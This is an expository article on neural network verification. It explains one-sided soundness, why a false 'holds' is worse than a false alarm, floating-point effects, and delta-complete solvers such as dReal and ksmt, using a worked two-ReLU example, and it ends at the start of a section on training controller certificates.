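# One-sided soundness in approximate verification, and which guarantees about neural networks survive it

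## What a verifier's answer means and which errors are dangerous

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try, so a network can pass every test and still fail on a nearby input. Much of the work on verification concerns image classifiers, which can change their answer when an image changes too little for a person to notice. Some of it concerns small networks that steer machines.

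Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that exact verification is NP-hard for the most common kind of network. The running time of every known exact method can therefore grow exponentially with the network's size. Most practical verifiers approximate instead, and the useful ones can be wrong in only one direction. One-sided soundness means that one of the two answers can be fully trusted, while the other may be wrong or approximate. Which answer must be trustworthy depends on the question.

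### Turning a requirement into a search for a counterexample

For a verifier, a network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and usually applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ReLU is therefore in one of two states, and fixing all of these states makes the whole network a linear function.

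A specification consists of an input region C and a condition on the output. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) writes it in the form most of the field uses: for all x in C, h(x) > 0, where h is the network plus a last step that reduces its output to one number. For an image classifier, that number is the score of the right class minus the best score among the wrong ones, and C contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most some small ε. Other specifications come from engineers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one for ACAS Xu, a system of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network must not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Reducing the output to one number loses little generality. Bunel and colleagues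 show that extra layers at the end of the network can encode any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities on its output.

To establish that h(x) is positive for every x in C, verifiers check whether C contains a counterexample, which is an x with h(x) ≤ 0. The answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists, and "unsat" means that none does, so the property holds. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which f(x) = x, x lies within 0.1 of 1, and the output must be at least 1. The query is sat because x = 0.99 is a counterexample.

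VNN-LIB, the standard file format for specifications, accepts only the negated requirement, so users have to write the negation by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. They can get this wrong. For a ten-class classifier, the requirement is that the right class beats *all* nine others, and its negation is that *at least one* of the nine matches or beats it. A user who writes "all nine match or beat it" makes the verifier search for a much more unusual input. An unsat answer is then easy to get and proves very little, even though the verifier has made no mistake.

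### A network small enough to check by hand

One tiny network is enough to illustrate most of what can go right and wrong:

y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

Both inputs range over [−1, 1], so C is a square. The property is that y is positive, and the query is whether the square contains a point with y ≤ 0.

With two ReLUs there are four cases. If x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, y = 3 − 2·x1. If only the first is positive, y = 3 − x1 − x2, and if only the second is, y = 3 − x1 + x2. In all three of these cases y is at least 1. If neither is positive, y = 3. The true minimum is therefore 1, which y reaches along the whole edge x1 = 1. The query is unsat and the property holds with a margin. If the requirement were y > 1.5, the point (1, 0) would be a counterexample, since y = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 there.

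Checking every case is an exact method, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Exact solvers avoid most of the cases by pruning. It takes less computation to find a lower bound, a number that is certainly no larger than the minimum of y. If that bound is above zero, the property holds. If it is below zero, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete* that no conclusion follows, because the network may be unsafe or the bound may be loose. Interval bounds, which take the least computation, are too loose to settle even this four-case example in one pass.

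### False assurances and false alarms

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown", and the property either holds or fails.

| Answer | The property really holds | The property really fails |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" | correct | **false assurance**: an unsafe network passes |
| "violated" | **false alarm**: someone investigates a safe network | correct |
| "unknown" | no claim, and a safe network stays unproved | no claim, and the fault stays unfound |

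A verifier is *sound* if it returns "holds" only when the property holds, which means it never makes the error in the top right cell. It is *complete* if it returns "holds" whenever the property holds. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "holds" is complete. People want a sound verifier to also return "holds" often.

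Some verifiers manage both, given enough time. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their verifier found a counterexample for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the rest. On bigger networks, an exact verifier with a time limit leaves some queries open, as an approximate one does.

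False alarms come from the approximation. A typical verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot. If one of the impossible outputs breaks the condition, some programs print "violated", as the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, while others print "unknown". A "violated" result without a counterexample may therefore mean only that the proof failed.

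For a safety claim, a false "holds" is much worse than a false "violated". After "holds", people stop looking for faults, the network goes into the aircraft, and the first sign of the mistake may be an accident. After a false "violated", an engineer looks for the fault, fails to find it, and then runs a slower, more precise method or retrains the network, which takes time and money. Too many false alarms do make a tool useless, and engineers switch it off. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares these two errors to those of a statistical hypothesis test. However, a test accepts some small rate of each error, whereas a sound verifier is supposed to never return a false "holds".

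Competition rules reflect the asymmetry only weakly. SV-COMP, a contest for verifiers of ordinary software, deducts 32 points for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). But it also awards 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for a correct alarm, so either error cancels sixteen correct answers of the same kind. VNN-COMP, the annual contest for neural network verifiers, treats the two errors alike. It awards 10 points for any correct answer, deducts 150 for any wrong one, and gives nothing for "unknown" (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). These scores are meant to rank tools and are a poor guide to the harm a false assurance would do in use.

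### Why "violated" is easy to check and "holds" is not

A counterexample is a concrete input, so anyone can run the network on it and check the output without trusting or understanding the verifier. VNN-COMP relies on this when two tools disagree. Kaulen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that returned "violated", and its answer counts only if its counterexample breaks the specification when the organisers run the network themselves. A verifier that produces counterexamples can therefore remove its own false alarms by running each one on the network before it answers.

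A "holds" answer comes with no input that can be run through the network to check it. It is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so testing a finite number of them cannot confirm it. Bunel and colleagues stress that the verifier must prove that no counterexample can exist, not just fail to find one. A false "holds" can therefore go undetected for a long time, because nothing contradicts it unless an attack or another tool finds a counterexample. Zhou and colleagues observe that on hard benchmark problems, usually none is found.

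The same asymmetry exists in SAT solving, the search for true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) notes that a satisfying assignment is easy to check, while a negative answer has no such obvious witness. The negative answer, which matters most for safety, is therefore harder to check. The SAT community found negative answers without certificates unreliable enough that its competition has required certificates for them since 2013.

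### When the query looks for something good

So far we have assumed that a query looks for something bad. Many queries instead look for something good, such as controller parameters that keep a car on the road from every starting position. Sat is then the welcome answer and the one that must be reliable, because a false sat would lead the engineer to accept a controller that does not work. A false unsat is safe, though it makes the engineer try another design unnecessarily.

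The example network shows the effect if we replace the 3 with an unknown constant b and ask for a value of at most 2.5 that keeps y positive on the whole square. The two ReLU terms add up to at most 2, so any b above 2 will do. But a solver that tolerates small numerical errors could return b = 1.95, which makes the output −0.05 along the entire edge x1 = 1. In the original query, which looked for a point with y ≤ 0, the same tolerance could at worst have produced a false alarm. An answer such as delta-sat, which guarantees only that a slightly relaxed version of the formula has a solution, is therefore harmless when the query looks for a violation but risky when it looks for a constant that prevents one.

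A single run of the network can confirm a counterexample, but it can't confirm that b = 2.2 works, because that claim covers every point of the square. The first answer should therefore be treated as a proposal, which is proved only when a second query for a counterexample, with b fixed at 2.2, returns unsat.

### Authors use "sound" in opposite senses

The definitions above are common in neural network verification, but some papers use others. *A Solver for a Theory of Strings and Bit-vectors* (2016) calls a solver sound if its unsat answers are right, and describes this as the standard definition for SMT solvers (which handle logic combined with arithmetic and other theories). *On Enumerating Short Projected Models* (Möhle, Sebastiani and Biere, 2021) uses the SAT convention, in which a solver is sound if any solution it returns is genuine, and complete if it finds a solution whenever one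 exists. A solver that wrongly returns unsat is therefore unsound by the 2016 paper's definition but only incomplete by the SAT convention.

The terminology also varies between sources. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reserves "sound" for verifiers whose proofs and counterexamples are both always right. *FAME* (2026) and a University of Washington lecture on program analysis describe the same kind of tool but use "positive" in opposite senses. *FAME* glosses soundness as "no false positives", where a positive is a certificate of safety. The lecture teaches that a sound tool *may* produce false positives, where a positive is an alarm.

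The meaning of "complete" also varies. In the 2019 survey, a complete solver never returns "unknown" and never raises a false alarm. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that it returns "true" for every true property. They point out that a plain search for counterexamples is then complete if it returns "true" when it finds none. It is usually quicker to ignore the adjective and check which answer comes with a proof. Another University of Washington course does this by contrasting tools that report "might be wrong" or "is right" with tools that report "is wrong" or "might be right".

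### Floating-point numbers

The proof that y is at least 1 treated x1, x2 and y as real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which store a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that places the binary point. Szász and colleagues describe the two usual formats. Single precision (binary32) has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, while double precision (binary64) has 1, 11 and 52. A leading digit that needs no storage brings the precision to 24 and 53 binary digits, or roughly 7 and 16 decimal digits. When the result of an operation falls between two representable numbers, the computer rounds it to one of them, normally the nearest.

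Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25, neighbouring binary32 numbers are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again, so 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0. Binary64 gives the correct answer, 1, but fails in the same way at 2^53. The result also depends on the order of operations. In binary64, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Every neuron computes a sum, often of hundreds of terms, and parallel hardware may add them in an order that varies between machines or even between runs.

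Rounding usually changes only the last digits, but a proof about real numbers does not guarantee that. If we add 2^24 to the example network's output and then subtract it, the network is still the same function on real numbers, with minimum 1. But binary32 arithmetic, working from left to right, gives 0 at the point (1, 0), so the property fails in the deployed arithmetic.

Floating-point arithmetic also weakens the one check that had seemed beyond dispute, which is running the network on a counterexample to confirm it. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition both strictly and with a tolerance of 10^−6, and the rankings differed in fifth and sixth place. One tool, SobolBox, was credited with 1,122 "holds" answers under strict scoring but only 740 with the tolerance,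 presumably because counterexamples that had narrowly failed to violate the specification now counted against it.

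## Decision procedures that tolerate a small numerical error

Checking four cases gave an exact answer for the example network, but that method fails when the query contains curved functions. A pendulum's equations of motion contain a sine, so any proof about a network that controls one has to handle sines, and some networks use exponentials instead of the ReLU. No algorithm can answer every query of this kind exactly.

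### Why sine makes the exact question undecidable

Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons and logic, though the known methods are extremely slow. No algorithm can do this once the sine function is added. Since sin(x) = 0 exactly when x is a whole multiple of π, a formula with sine can force a real variable to be an integer. It can then express any polynomial equation that has to be solved in integers, and no algorithm can tell in general whether such an equation has a solution. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* that an algorithm for deciding formulas with sine would solve this problem.

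This argument needs variables with unlimited range, because there are infinitely many integers. Bounding the variables might therefore make formulas with only addition, multiplication and sine decidable, a question that Gao and colleagues left open. Bounding is not enough for formulas with arbitrary computable functions. For any computer program, Gao and colleagues construct a number a that is zero if the program runs forever and positive if it stops, and smaller the later it stops. Running the program for long enough gives a to any desired precision, but deciding whether a = 0 exactly would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Bounding variables cannot help here, because the formula "a = 0" contains none. The difficulty comes from the exact comparison with zero, since a number that is zero to a million digits may still be positive.

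### Unsat and delta-sat

In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) proposed dropping the requirement for exact comparisons for only one of the two answers. Their formulas are bounded, meaning that every variable ranges over an interval with finite endpoints. Such a formula states that some values in these intervals satisfy a combination of equations and inequalities. It can contain any function that a computer can approximate to any desired precision, including exponentials, sines and the solutions of well-behaved differential equations.

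The delta-weakening of a formula is defined on a standard form, an "and" of clauses, each of which is an "or" of equations f(x) = 0. An inequality g(x) ≥ 0 becomes the equation g(x) − v = 0, where v is a new variable that ranges from 0 to some number above the maximum of g. The weakening replaces each equation f(x) = 0 with |f(x)| ≤ δ, where δ is a small positive number that the user chooses, so g(x) ≥ 0 in effect becomes g(x) ≥ −δ. The intervals of the original variables stay the same. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, but a solution of the weakened formula may not solve the original.

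A procedure is *delta-complete* if it always terminates with one of two correct answers:

- **unsat**: the original formula has no solution.
- **delta-sat**: the weakened formula has a solution.

Sometimes both statements are true, and the procedure may then return either. The example network shows all the possibilities. Its output y = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) has minimum 1 on the square. With δ = 0.01:

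| Query: is there an input with | Weakened query | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0.9 | y ≤ 0.91 | only unsat, since y never falls below 1 |
| y ≤ 0.999 | y ≤ 1.009 | unsat or delta-sat: the original has no solution, but (1, 0) solves the weakened query |
| y ≤ 1 | y ≤ 1.01 | only delta-sat, since y = 1 at (1, 0) |

Unsat is thus an exact answer, while delta-sat may be a false alarm, as it would be for y ≤ 0.999. Two correct solvers can give different answers to that query. The user can usually resolve the disagreement by choosing a smaller δ. At δ = 0.0005, the weakened query is y ≤ 0.9995, and only unsat is correct. For y ≤ 1, the answer stays delta-sat however small δ is.

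### Why the weakened question is always decidable

The proof describes how to build a solver, though a very slow one. It relies on the fact that every computable function on a closed, bounded region has a computable *modulus of continuity*, a rule that converts a tolerance on the output into a distance between inputs. Any two inputs closer than that distance have outputs within the tolerance of each other. In the example network, if neither input changes by more than h, y changes by at most 2h.

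The procedure of Gao and colleagues has four steps:

1. Use the moduli to find a distance ε such that every function in the formula changes by less than δ/4 between points closer than ε.
2. Lay a grid over the region so that every point of the region is within ε of a grid point.
3. At each grid point, compute each function with an error below δ/8, and count the equation f(x) = 0 as satisfied if the computed value is less than δ/2 in size.
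4. Return delta-sat if the whole formula comes out true at some grid point, and unsat if it comes out false at all of them.

Suppose the formula comes out true at a grid point. The true values of the functions that made it true are then below δ/2 + δ/8 = 5δ/8 in size. This is less than δ, so the weakened formula has a solution. (If the grid point lies just outside an open interval, a nearby point inside will do.)

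Now suppose it is false at every grid point. Then each grid point has a clause in which every equation failed, so every function in that clause has a true absolute value of at least δ/2 − δ/8 = 3δ/8 there. Within ε of the grid point, the functions change by less than δ/4, so their absolute values stay above δ/8 and none of the clause's equations can hold. Every point in the region is within ε of a grid point, so the original formula has no solution.

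The same argument works on the inequality y ≤ c, with the test that the computed y − c is less than δ/2. For δ = 0.01, a grid spacing of 0.001 is fine enough and puts about 4 million points in the square. For c = 0.9, every point fails the test and the procedure returns unsat. For c = 0.999, the point (1, 0) passes, so this procedure raises the false alarm. For c = 0.995, y − c at (1, 0) is 0.005, exactly on the threshold, so a tiny evaluation error decides the answer, but both answers are correct there. Brauße, Korovin and colleagues (2021), in *The ksmt calculus is a δ-complete decision procedure for non-linear constraints*, attribute decidability to this overlap between the two answers. Without it, the procedure would have to decide exactly which side of a threshold some numbers fall on, which finite precision cannot always do.

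The grid method needs a bounded domain because a finite grid cannot cover an infinite region, and because a function such as x² gets steeper without limit and so has no single modulus on the whole real line. No other method can handle unbounded domains either. The proof uses the equation a·x = 1, where a is the number from the halting argument. If the program stops, a is positive and x = 1/a is a solution. If it runs forever, a is 0, so a·x is 0 for every x. For any δ below 1, the weakened equation therefore has a solution exactly when the original does, and a solver that handled unbounded x would again solve the halting problem. If x cannot exceed some bound u, a solution requires a to be at least 1/u. This happens only if the program stops within a certain number of steps, and a computer can run it for that many steps to check.

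### How hard the weakened question is

The grid grows very fast with the number of variables. At the same spacing of 0.001, the number of grid points for a 784-pixel image would have more than 2,500 digits. But one good grid point is enough to confirm a delta-sat answer, and its coordinates take relatively few digits to write down. This puts the problem in NP when a computer can evaluate the functions quickly, as it can with polynomials, exponentials and sines. Gao and colleagues also show that the problem is NP-complete by translating Boolean satisfiability into it. Their companion paper encodes "true" as x > 0 and "false" as x < −1, a gap too wide for any δ below 1/2 to close. If the formulas contain Lipschitz-continuous differential equations (those in which the rate of change never varies too abruptly with the state), the problem can be PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder.

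Exact verification of ReLU networks is already NP-hard, so the tolerance does not speed it up in the worst case. It helps with formulas that contain curved functions, where it turns an undecidable problem into one about as hard as those SAT solvers already handle.

The NP result requires formulas to draw on a fixed, finite collection of functions, because evaluating nested functions can take time exponential in the depth of nesting. This condition matters for deep networks because they are built from nested functions. Giving each neuron its own variable and equation avoids the nesting, but δ then loosens every neuron's equation separately. In the example network, with one equation for each ReLU and one for y, the weakened equations let y fall to 0.97. Delta-sat is then a correct answer to every query y ≤ c with c ≥ 0.96. When the whole network is a single expression, delta-sat is correct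 only for c ≥ 0.99. In a deeper network with large weights, later layers can greatly multiply the early errors.

### Pruning and splitting boxes

Practical solvers replace the grid with *interval constraint propagation*. They work on boxes, which assign an interval to each variable, and use interval arithmetic to compute, for each function, an interval that certainly contains all its values on the box. Starting with the full input region, the solver repeats the following steps:

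1. Take a box from the list of boxes still to be checked. If there are none left, return unsat.
2. Prune it, which means using the constraints to cut away parts that cannot contain a solution. Repeat until nothing more comes off.
3. If the box is now empty, go back to step 1.
4. If it is smaller than a preset size, return delta-sat.
5. Otherwise split it in two, put both halves on the list, and go back to step 1.

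Pruning alone can refute the query y ≤ 0.9. The query requires the two ReLU terms to add up to at least 2.1. Neither can exceed 2 on the square, so each must be at least 0.1. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least 0.1, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie between −0.9 and 0.9. On this smaller box neither term can exceed 1.9, so each must be at least 0.2, and x2 must lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Each pass takes another 0.1 off both ends of the range for x2. The eleventh pass leaves the box empty, and the solver returns unsat without splitting any boxes.

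For y ≤ 0.999, each pass removes only 0.001 from each end, so the same proof takes about 1,000 passes. A solver that stops pruning when progress is this slow will start splitting instead. It can then end with a tiny box along the edge x1 = 1 that it has not excluded, and return delta-sat. The same algorithm can therefore return either of the answers the definition allows, depending on its settings.

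Gao and colleagues prove that this method is delta-complete, for a small enough preset size, if and only if pruning never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and leaves a box only when the interval computed for each function on it contains zero. Without the first condition, the search might not end. Whether unsat can be trusted depends on the second, since a pruning step that emptied every box would make the solver certify everything as safe. Because the ends of the intervals are floating-point numbers, the solver also has to round them outward to avoid losing a solution.

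The condition on surviving boxes turned out to be too weak. Suppose the interval computed for f(x) = x² + 1 is always [−100, 100]. That interval contains every value of f on [−1, 1], but it also contains zero, so pruning may keep every box. The solver would then return delta-sat for x² + 1 = 0, although f is never below 1. After Andreas Eggers and Martin Fränzle pointed out technical difficulties, *Satisfiability Modulo ODEs* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2013) added the requirement that the computed intervals shrink along with the boxes, at least down to width δ. It also changed the stopping rule in step 4 to check the width of the function's interval instead of the size of the box. The weak condition affected only delta-sat answers. An unsat answer would have been correct even with the interval [−100, 100].

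Interval propagation handles a list of constraints that must all hold. For formulas containing "or", the solver combines it with a SAT solver, which treats each equation as a true/false symbol and selects a set of equations that would make the formula true. Interval propagation checks that set, and if the set has no solution, the SAT solver selects another. The combined solver returns delta-sat as soon as one set passes the check and unsat only when every selected set has failed. For the example network, the sets could be the four combinations of ReLU states.

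The open-source solver dReal implements this design. In the 2013 experiments, its largest problem was a model of atrial fibrillation (a heart rhythm disorder) with 280 nonlinear differential equations and 616 variables. dReal returned delta-sat after about five and a half hours, with δ = 0.001. The unsat results came from smaller problems. The largest of these, a bouncing ball with 82 equations and 246 variables, took under a second. The experiments therefore give more evidence that dReal can find possible behaviours of large systems than that it can rule them out.

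Brauße and colleagues proved delta-completeness for a quite different solver design, ksmt. Like the grid proof, it checks individual points, but only as needed. It picks a value for every variable and evaluates the curved functions at that point with an error of at most δ/4. If a constraint clearly fails, the modulus of continuity gives a neighbourhood of the point in which it must also fail, and ksmt excludes that neighbourhood from the rest of the search. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such neighbourhoods, so the search ends. ksmt uses exact real arithmetic instead of floating-point numbers, increasing the precision as required, and it never weakens linear constraints. A ReLU network can be written entirely as "and" and "or" combinations of linear constraints, so under this definition only unsat would be correct for y ≤ 0.999.

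### Formulas that combine "there exists" and "for all"

A search for a counterexample involves only "there exists". Design problems also need "for all", as when an engineer looks for a constant b that keeps the output positive for every input. In the companion paper, Gao and colleagues extend decidability to bounded formulas that alternate the two in any way. Their proof turns the formula into a number. A comparison t > 0 contributes the value of t, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "There exists x" takes the maximum over the interval of x, and "for all x" takes the minimum. The formula is true if the resulting number is positive and false if it is negative. Maxima and minima of computable functions over bounded intervals are computable, so the procedure can approximate this number closely and compare it with δ/2.

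If the approximation is at least δ/2, the number must be positive, so the formula is true. If it is lower, the number must be below δ, so the formula's *delta-strengthening*, in which every comparison is harder to satisfy by δ, is false. The answer "true" is therefore exact. Applying the same procedure to the negated formula makes "false" exact instead, which is the arrangement behind unsat and delta-sat. Users can thus choose which answer is exact. *Descriptive Control Theory* (Gao, 2014) recommends weakening the formula when checking that a property holds and strengthening it when searching for parameters.

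This matters when we search for a constant b to replace the 3 in the example network. If b can be at most 1.995, then b − 2 is at most −0.005, so every b fails. With δ = 0.01, a procedure based on weakening is still allowed to report success, but one based on strengthening is not.

Each alternation between existential and universal quantifiers raises the complexity by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP. When the problem includes Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, it is PSPACE-complete regardless of the number of alternations.

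Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, built a practical solver for problems with one quantifier alternation on top of dReal. It searches over boxes of candidate designs. For each box, it runs an inner query for an input that breaks the requirement, then uses that input to prune the box. The inner query is also only delta-complete, so it may return an input that does not quite break the requirement. Such a false counterexample prunes nothing, so the outer search would keep splitting until it reached a tiny box and would then accept it, even if the designs inside were bad. Kong and colleagues prevent this by making the inner query stricter by ε and solving it with a tolerance δ′ smaller than ε, so that every counterexample is genuine. They also keep ε smaller than δ, so that a box with no counterexample is good to within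 δ. In their experiments, they set ε to 0.99δ and δ′ to 0.98δ.

This solver weakens the overall formula, so it can accept a design that fails the original one. A safety margin in the formula makes up for that. One test problem was to find a Lyapunov function for a damped pendulum, that is, a positive function that decreases along every motion and so proves that the pendulum settles. The formula required the function to exceed 0.5 and its rate of change to be below −0.5, with δ = 0.05, so even after weakening the two values are above 0.45 and below −0.45. The weakening also shrinks the region covered. The original formula covered states at a distance between 0.1 and 1 from rest, but delta-sat guarantees the result only between about 0.245 and 0.975. In another test problem, the damped Mathieu system, the formula used thresholds of 0 and left no margin, so delta-sat alone would have allowed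 a function that fails. A short calculation by hand confirms that the function the solver returned does work.

### Does delta-sat reveal a fragile system?

Gao and colleagues argue that a delta-sat answer is useful even when it is a false alarm. If the system is safe but a change of size δ would make it unsafe, they say, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice", and the engineer ought to know. Gao makes the stronger claim that the loosened formula is the one that matters in practice, since any reasoning about continuous systems involves numerical error.

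A delta-sat answer can point to a real weakness, since nobody should be comfortable with an aircraft that is safe by a margin of 10^−9, but whether the answer is correct also depends on how the formula is written. Multiplying both sides of y ≤ 0.999 by 1,000 doesn't change the query's meaning. With δ = 0.01, however, the weakened form changes from y ≤ 1.009 to 1,000·y ≤ 999.01, or y ≤ 0.99901. Delta-sat was a correct answer to the first version and is a wrong answer to the second, although the network is just as fragile as before. Introducing separate equations for the neurons has the opposite effect and makes the same network look more fragile.

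Physical disturbances also differ from δ. A gust of wind, a heavier load or a faulty sensor changes the inputs or the laws of motion in particular ways, by amounts that have units. The weakening leaves the input intervals unchanged and loosens every equation by the same number, including equations that hold by definition. If a formula uses separate variables for the sine and cosine of an angle, the weakened version allows pairs of values that no angle has. A delta-sat answer may therefore depend on behaviour that no disturbance could cause.

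Unsat does not show that a system is robust, because it is a correct answer even for y ≤ 0.999, where the margin is only 0.001, a tenth of δ. An engineer can account for a disturbance by adding it to the formula as a variable with its own range. Unsat then covers every disturbance in that range.

The argument from fragility is best read as a reason to investigate delta-sat answers, with a δ that fits the units of the problem. The reliability of unsat answers doesn't depend on this argument. Its proponents don't apply it to mathematical theorems, which involve no physical system. For theorems, they recommend decreasing δ until the solver returns unsat. This is also good advice for networks, and it succeeds, given enough time, whenever the property holds with some margin, however small.

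### Robust formulas and quasi-decidability

Stefan Ratschan and others had worked on a similar idea before 2012, but they gave up guaranteed termination instead. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, call a formula *robust* if its truth value survives all sufficiently small changes to the functions in it. The claim that sin(x) = 0 has a solution between −1 and 1 is robust, because it stays true after a slight change to the sine curve. The claim that sin(x) = 1 has a solution between 1 and 2 is not robust, because it becomes false if the 1 on the right side of the equation increases at all. A *quasi-decision procedure* must terminate with the exact answer on every robust formula. On other formulas it may run forever, but it must never return a wrong answer.

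For the example network, such a procedure would return "false" for y ≤ 0.999, because the formula stays false under changes smaller than 0.001. It would return "true" for y ≤ 1.1 and might never stop for y ≤ 1. A delta-complete procedure always stops, but its positive answer is weaker, because it could return delta-sat for both y ≤ 1.1 and y ≤ 0.999, and the user could not tell from the answer alone which query has a solution. Knowing in advance which formulas are far enough from the borderline for delta-sat to be exact would help, but Gao and colleagues show in the companion paper that no algorithm can determine this in general.

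The difference is greatest for equations. Franek and colleagues point out that a delta-complete procedure cannot prove even that x = 0 has a solution between −10 and 10, since it can only report that |x| ≤ δ has one. Their method uses continuity. A continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other must be zero somewhere in between, and a small change to the function does not alter that. The topological degree extends this argument to several equations in several variables.

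The method covers only formulas in which each "there exists" block has at least as many equations as variables, or no equations at all. The query y ≤ c qualifies if the network is written as one expression, but not if each neuron has its own variable, since there are then five variables and only three equations. Franek and colleagues also prove that no procedure can handle all systems of equations and inequalities if its only information about the functions comes from computing intervals for them. They present their algorithm only as a proof that the problem can be solved, and don't claim that it is fast enough to use.

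A delta-complete procedure can also give a firm "yes" or "no" for formulas in any class that contains the negation of each of its members. One runs it on the formula and its negation side by side, with ever smaller δ, until one run returns unsat, the exact answer. For a network query, one can usually get a firm "yes" more directly by running the network on a point from the small box that the solver returns with delta-sat.

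## Using delta-decisions to certify neural controllers

The tolerance δ matters for networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, exp(x)/(exp(x) + 1), or the similar S-shaped tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. It also matters when a solver has to check a network together with the equations of motion of the machine it controls. Verifying a ReLU network on its own does not require δ, since the problem is NP-complete and an exact method always terminates.

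### Smooth activations and an open problem in logic

Nobody knows whether exact verification is possible for deep networks with sigmoids. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) links this to a question Tarski posed in the 1950s, whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparisons and the exponential function. The paper covers networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a rarer activation defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). An algorithm can verify all such networks exactly if and only if the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

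One direction of the proof is easy. The equation y = sigmoid(x) means the same as (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x), and similar substitutions work for the other activations, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks. The other direction is harder because a network can multiply its values only by constants, and Tarski's formulas multiply variables. Isac and colleagues recover the logarithm from the activations. For x between 0 and 1,

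ln(x) = sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and give a restricted exponential function, which a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie shows is sufficient. Because the identity relies on NLReLU, the equivalence remains unproved for networks that use only the common activations. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that exact verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

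Macintyre and Wilkie also showed that the answer to Tarski's question is yes if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture limits the algebraic relations between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, gave a new proof of the same result, also assuming the conjecture. Schanuel's conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) described a weaker version that holds.

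The open question doesn't matter in practice if a small error is allowed. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's largest output to within a fixed error is NP-complete for any Lipschitz-continuous activation, including the sigmoid.

### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A controller reads the state of a machine, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and chooses a force. Engineers usually want the machine to settle at a resting state, called the equilibrium. Gao writes the basic form of stability as a formula: for every distance ε, there is a starting distance such that a system that starts within that distance of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. This formula alternates quantifiers, contains the solution of a differential equation and covers unlimited time, so it is not one of the bounded formulas that delta-complete procedures can decide.

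A Lyapunov function, like the one Kong and colleagues' solver found for the damped pendulum, avoids these difficulties. Its value V(x) is zero at the equilibrium and positive at every other state x, and it falls along every motion, roughly as the pendulum's energy does. Checking these conditions doesn't require solving the equations of motion, because the equations directly give each state variable's rate of change. Multiplying each of these rates by the slope of V in that variable and adding the products gives the rate of change of V. A solver can therefore search for a violation, which is a single state other than the equilibrium where V is not positive or not falling.

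Suppose V meets these conditions on a region D, and the set of states where V is at most β lies entirely inside D. V cannot rise above β along a path that starts in this set, so the path never leaves it. Such a set is called a region of attraction. Other states in D may not be safe, because a path from them may leave D before it turns back.

A barrier certificate proves that a system never reaches an unsafe state, whether or not it settles. It is a function B that is at most zero at every permitted starting state and positive at every unsafe one. If B is falling wherever it equals zero, no path can lead from a starting state to an unsafe one. For a system that moves in discrete steps, the condition is instead that whenever B is at most zero, it is still at most zero after the next step.

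### Training a candidate and searching for violations

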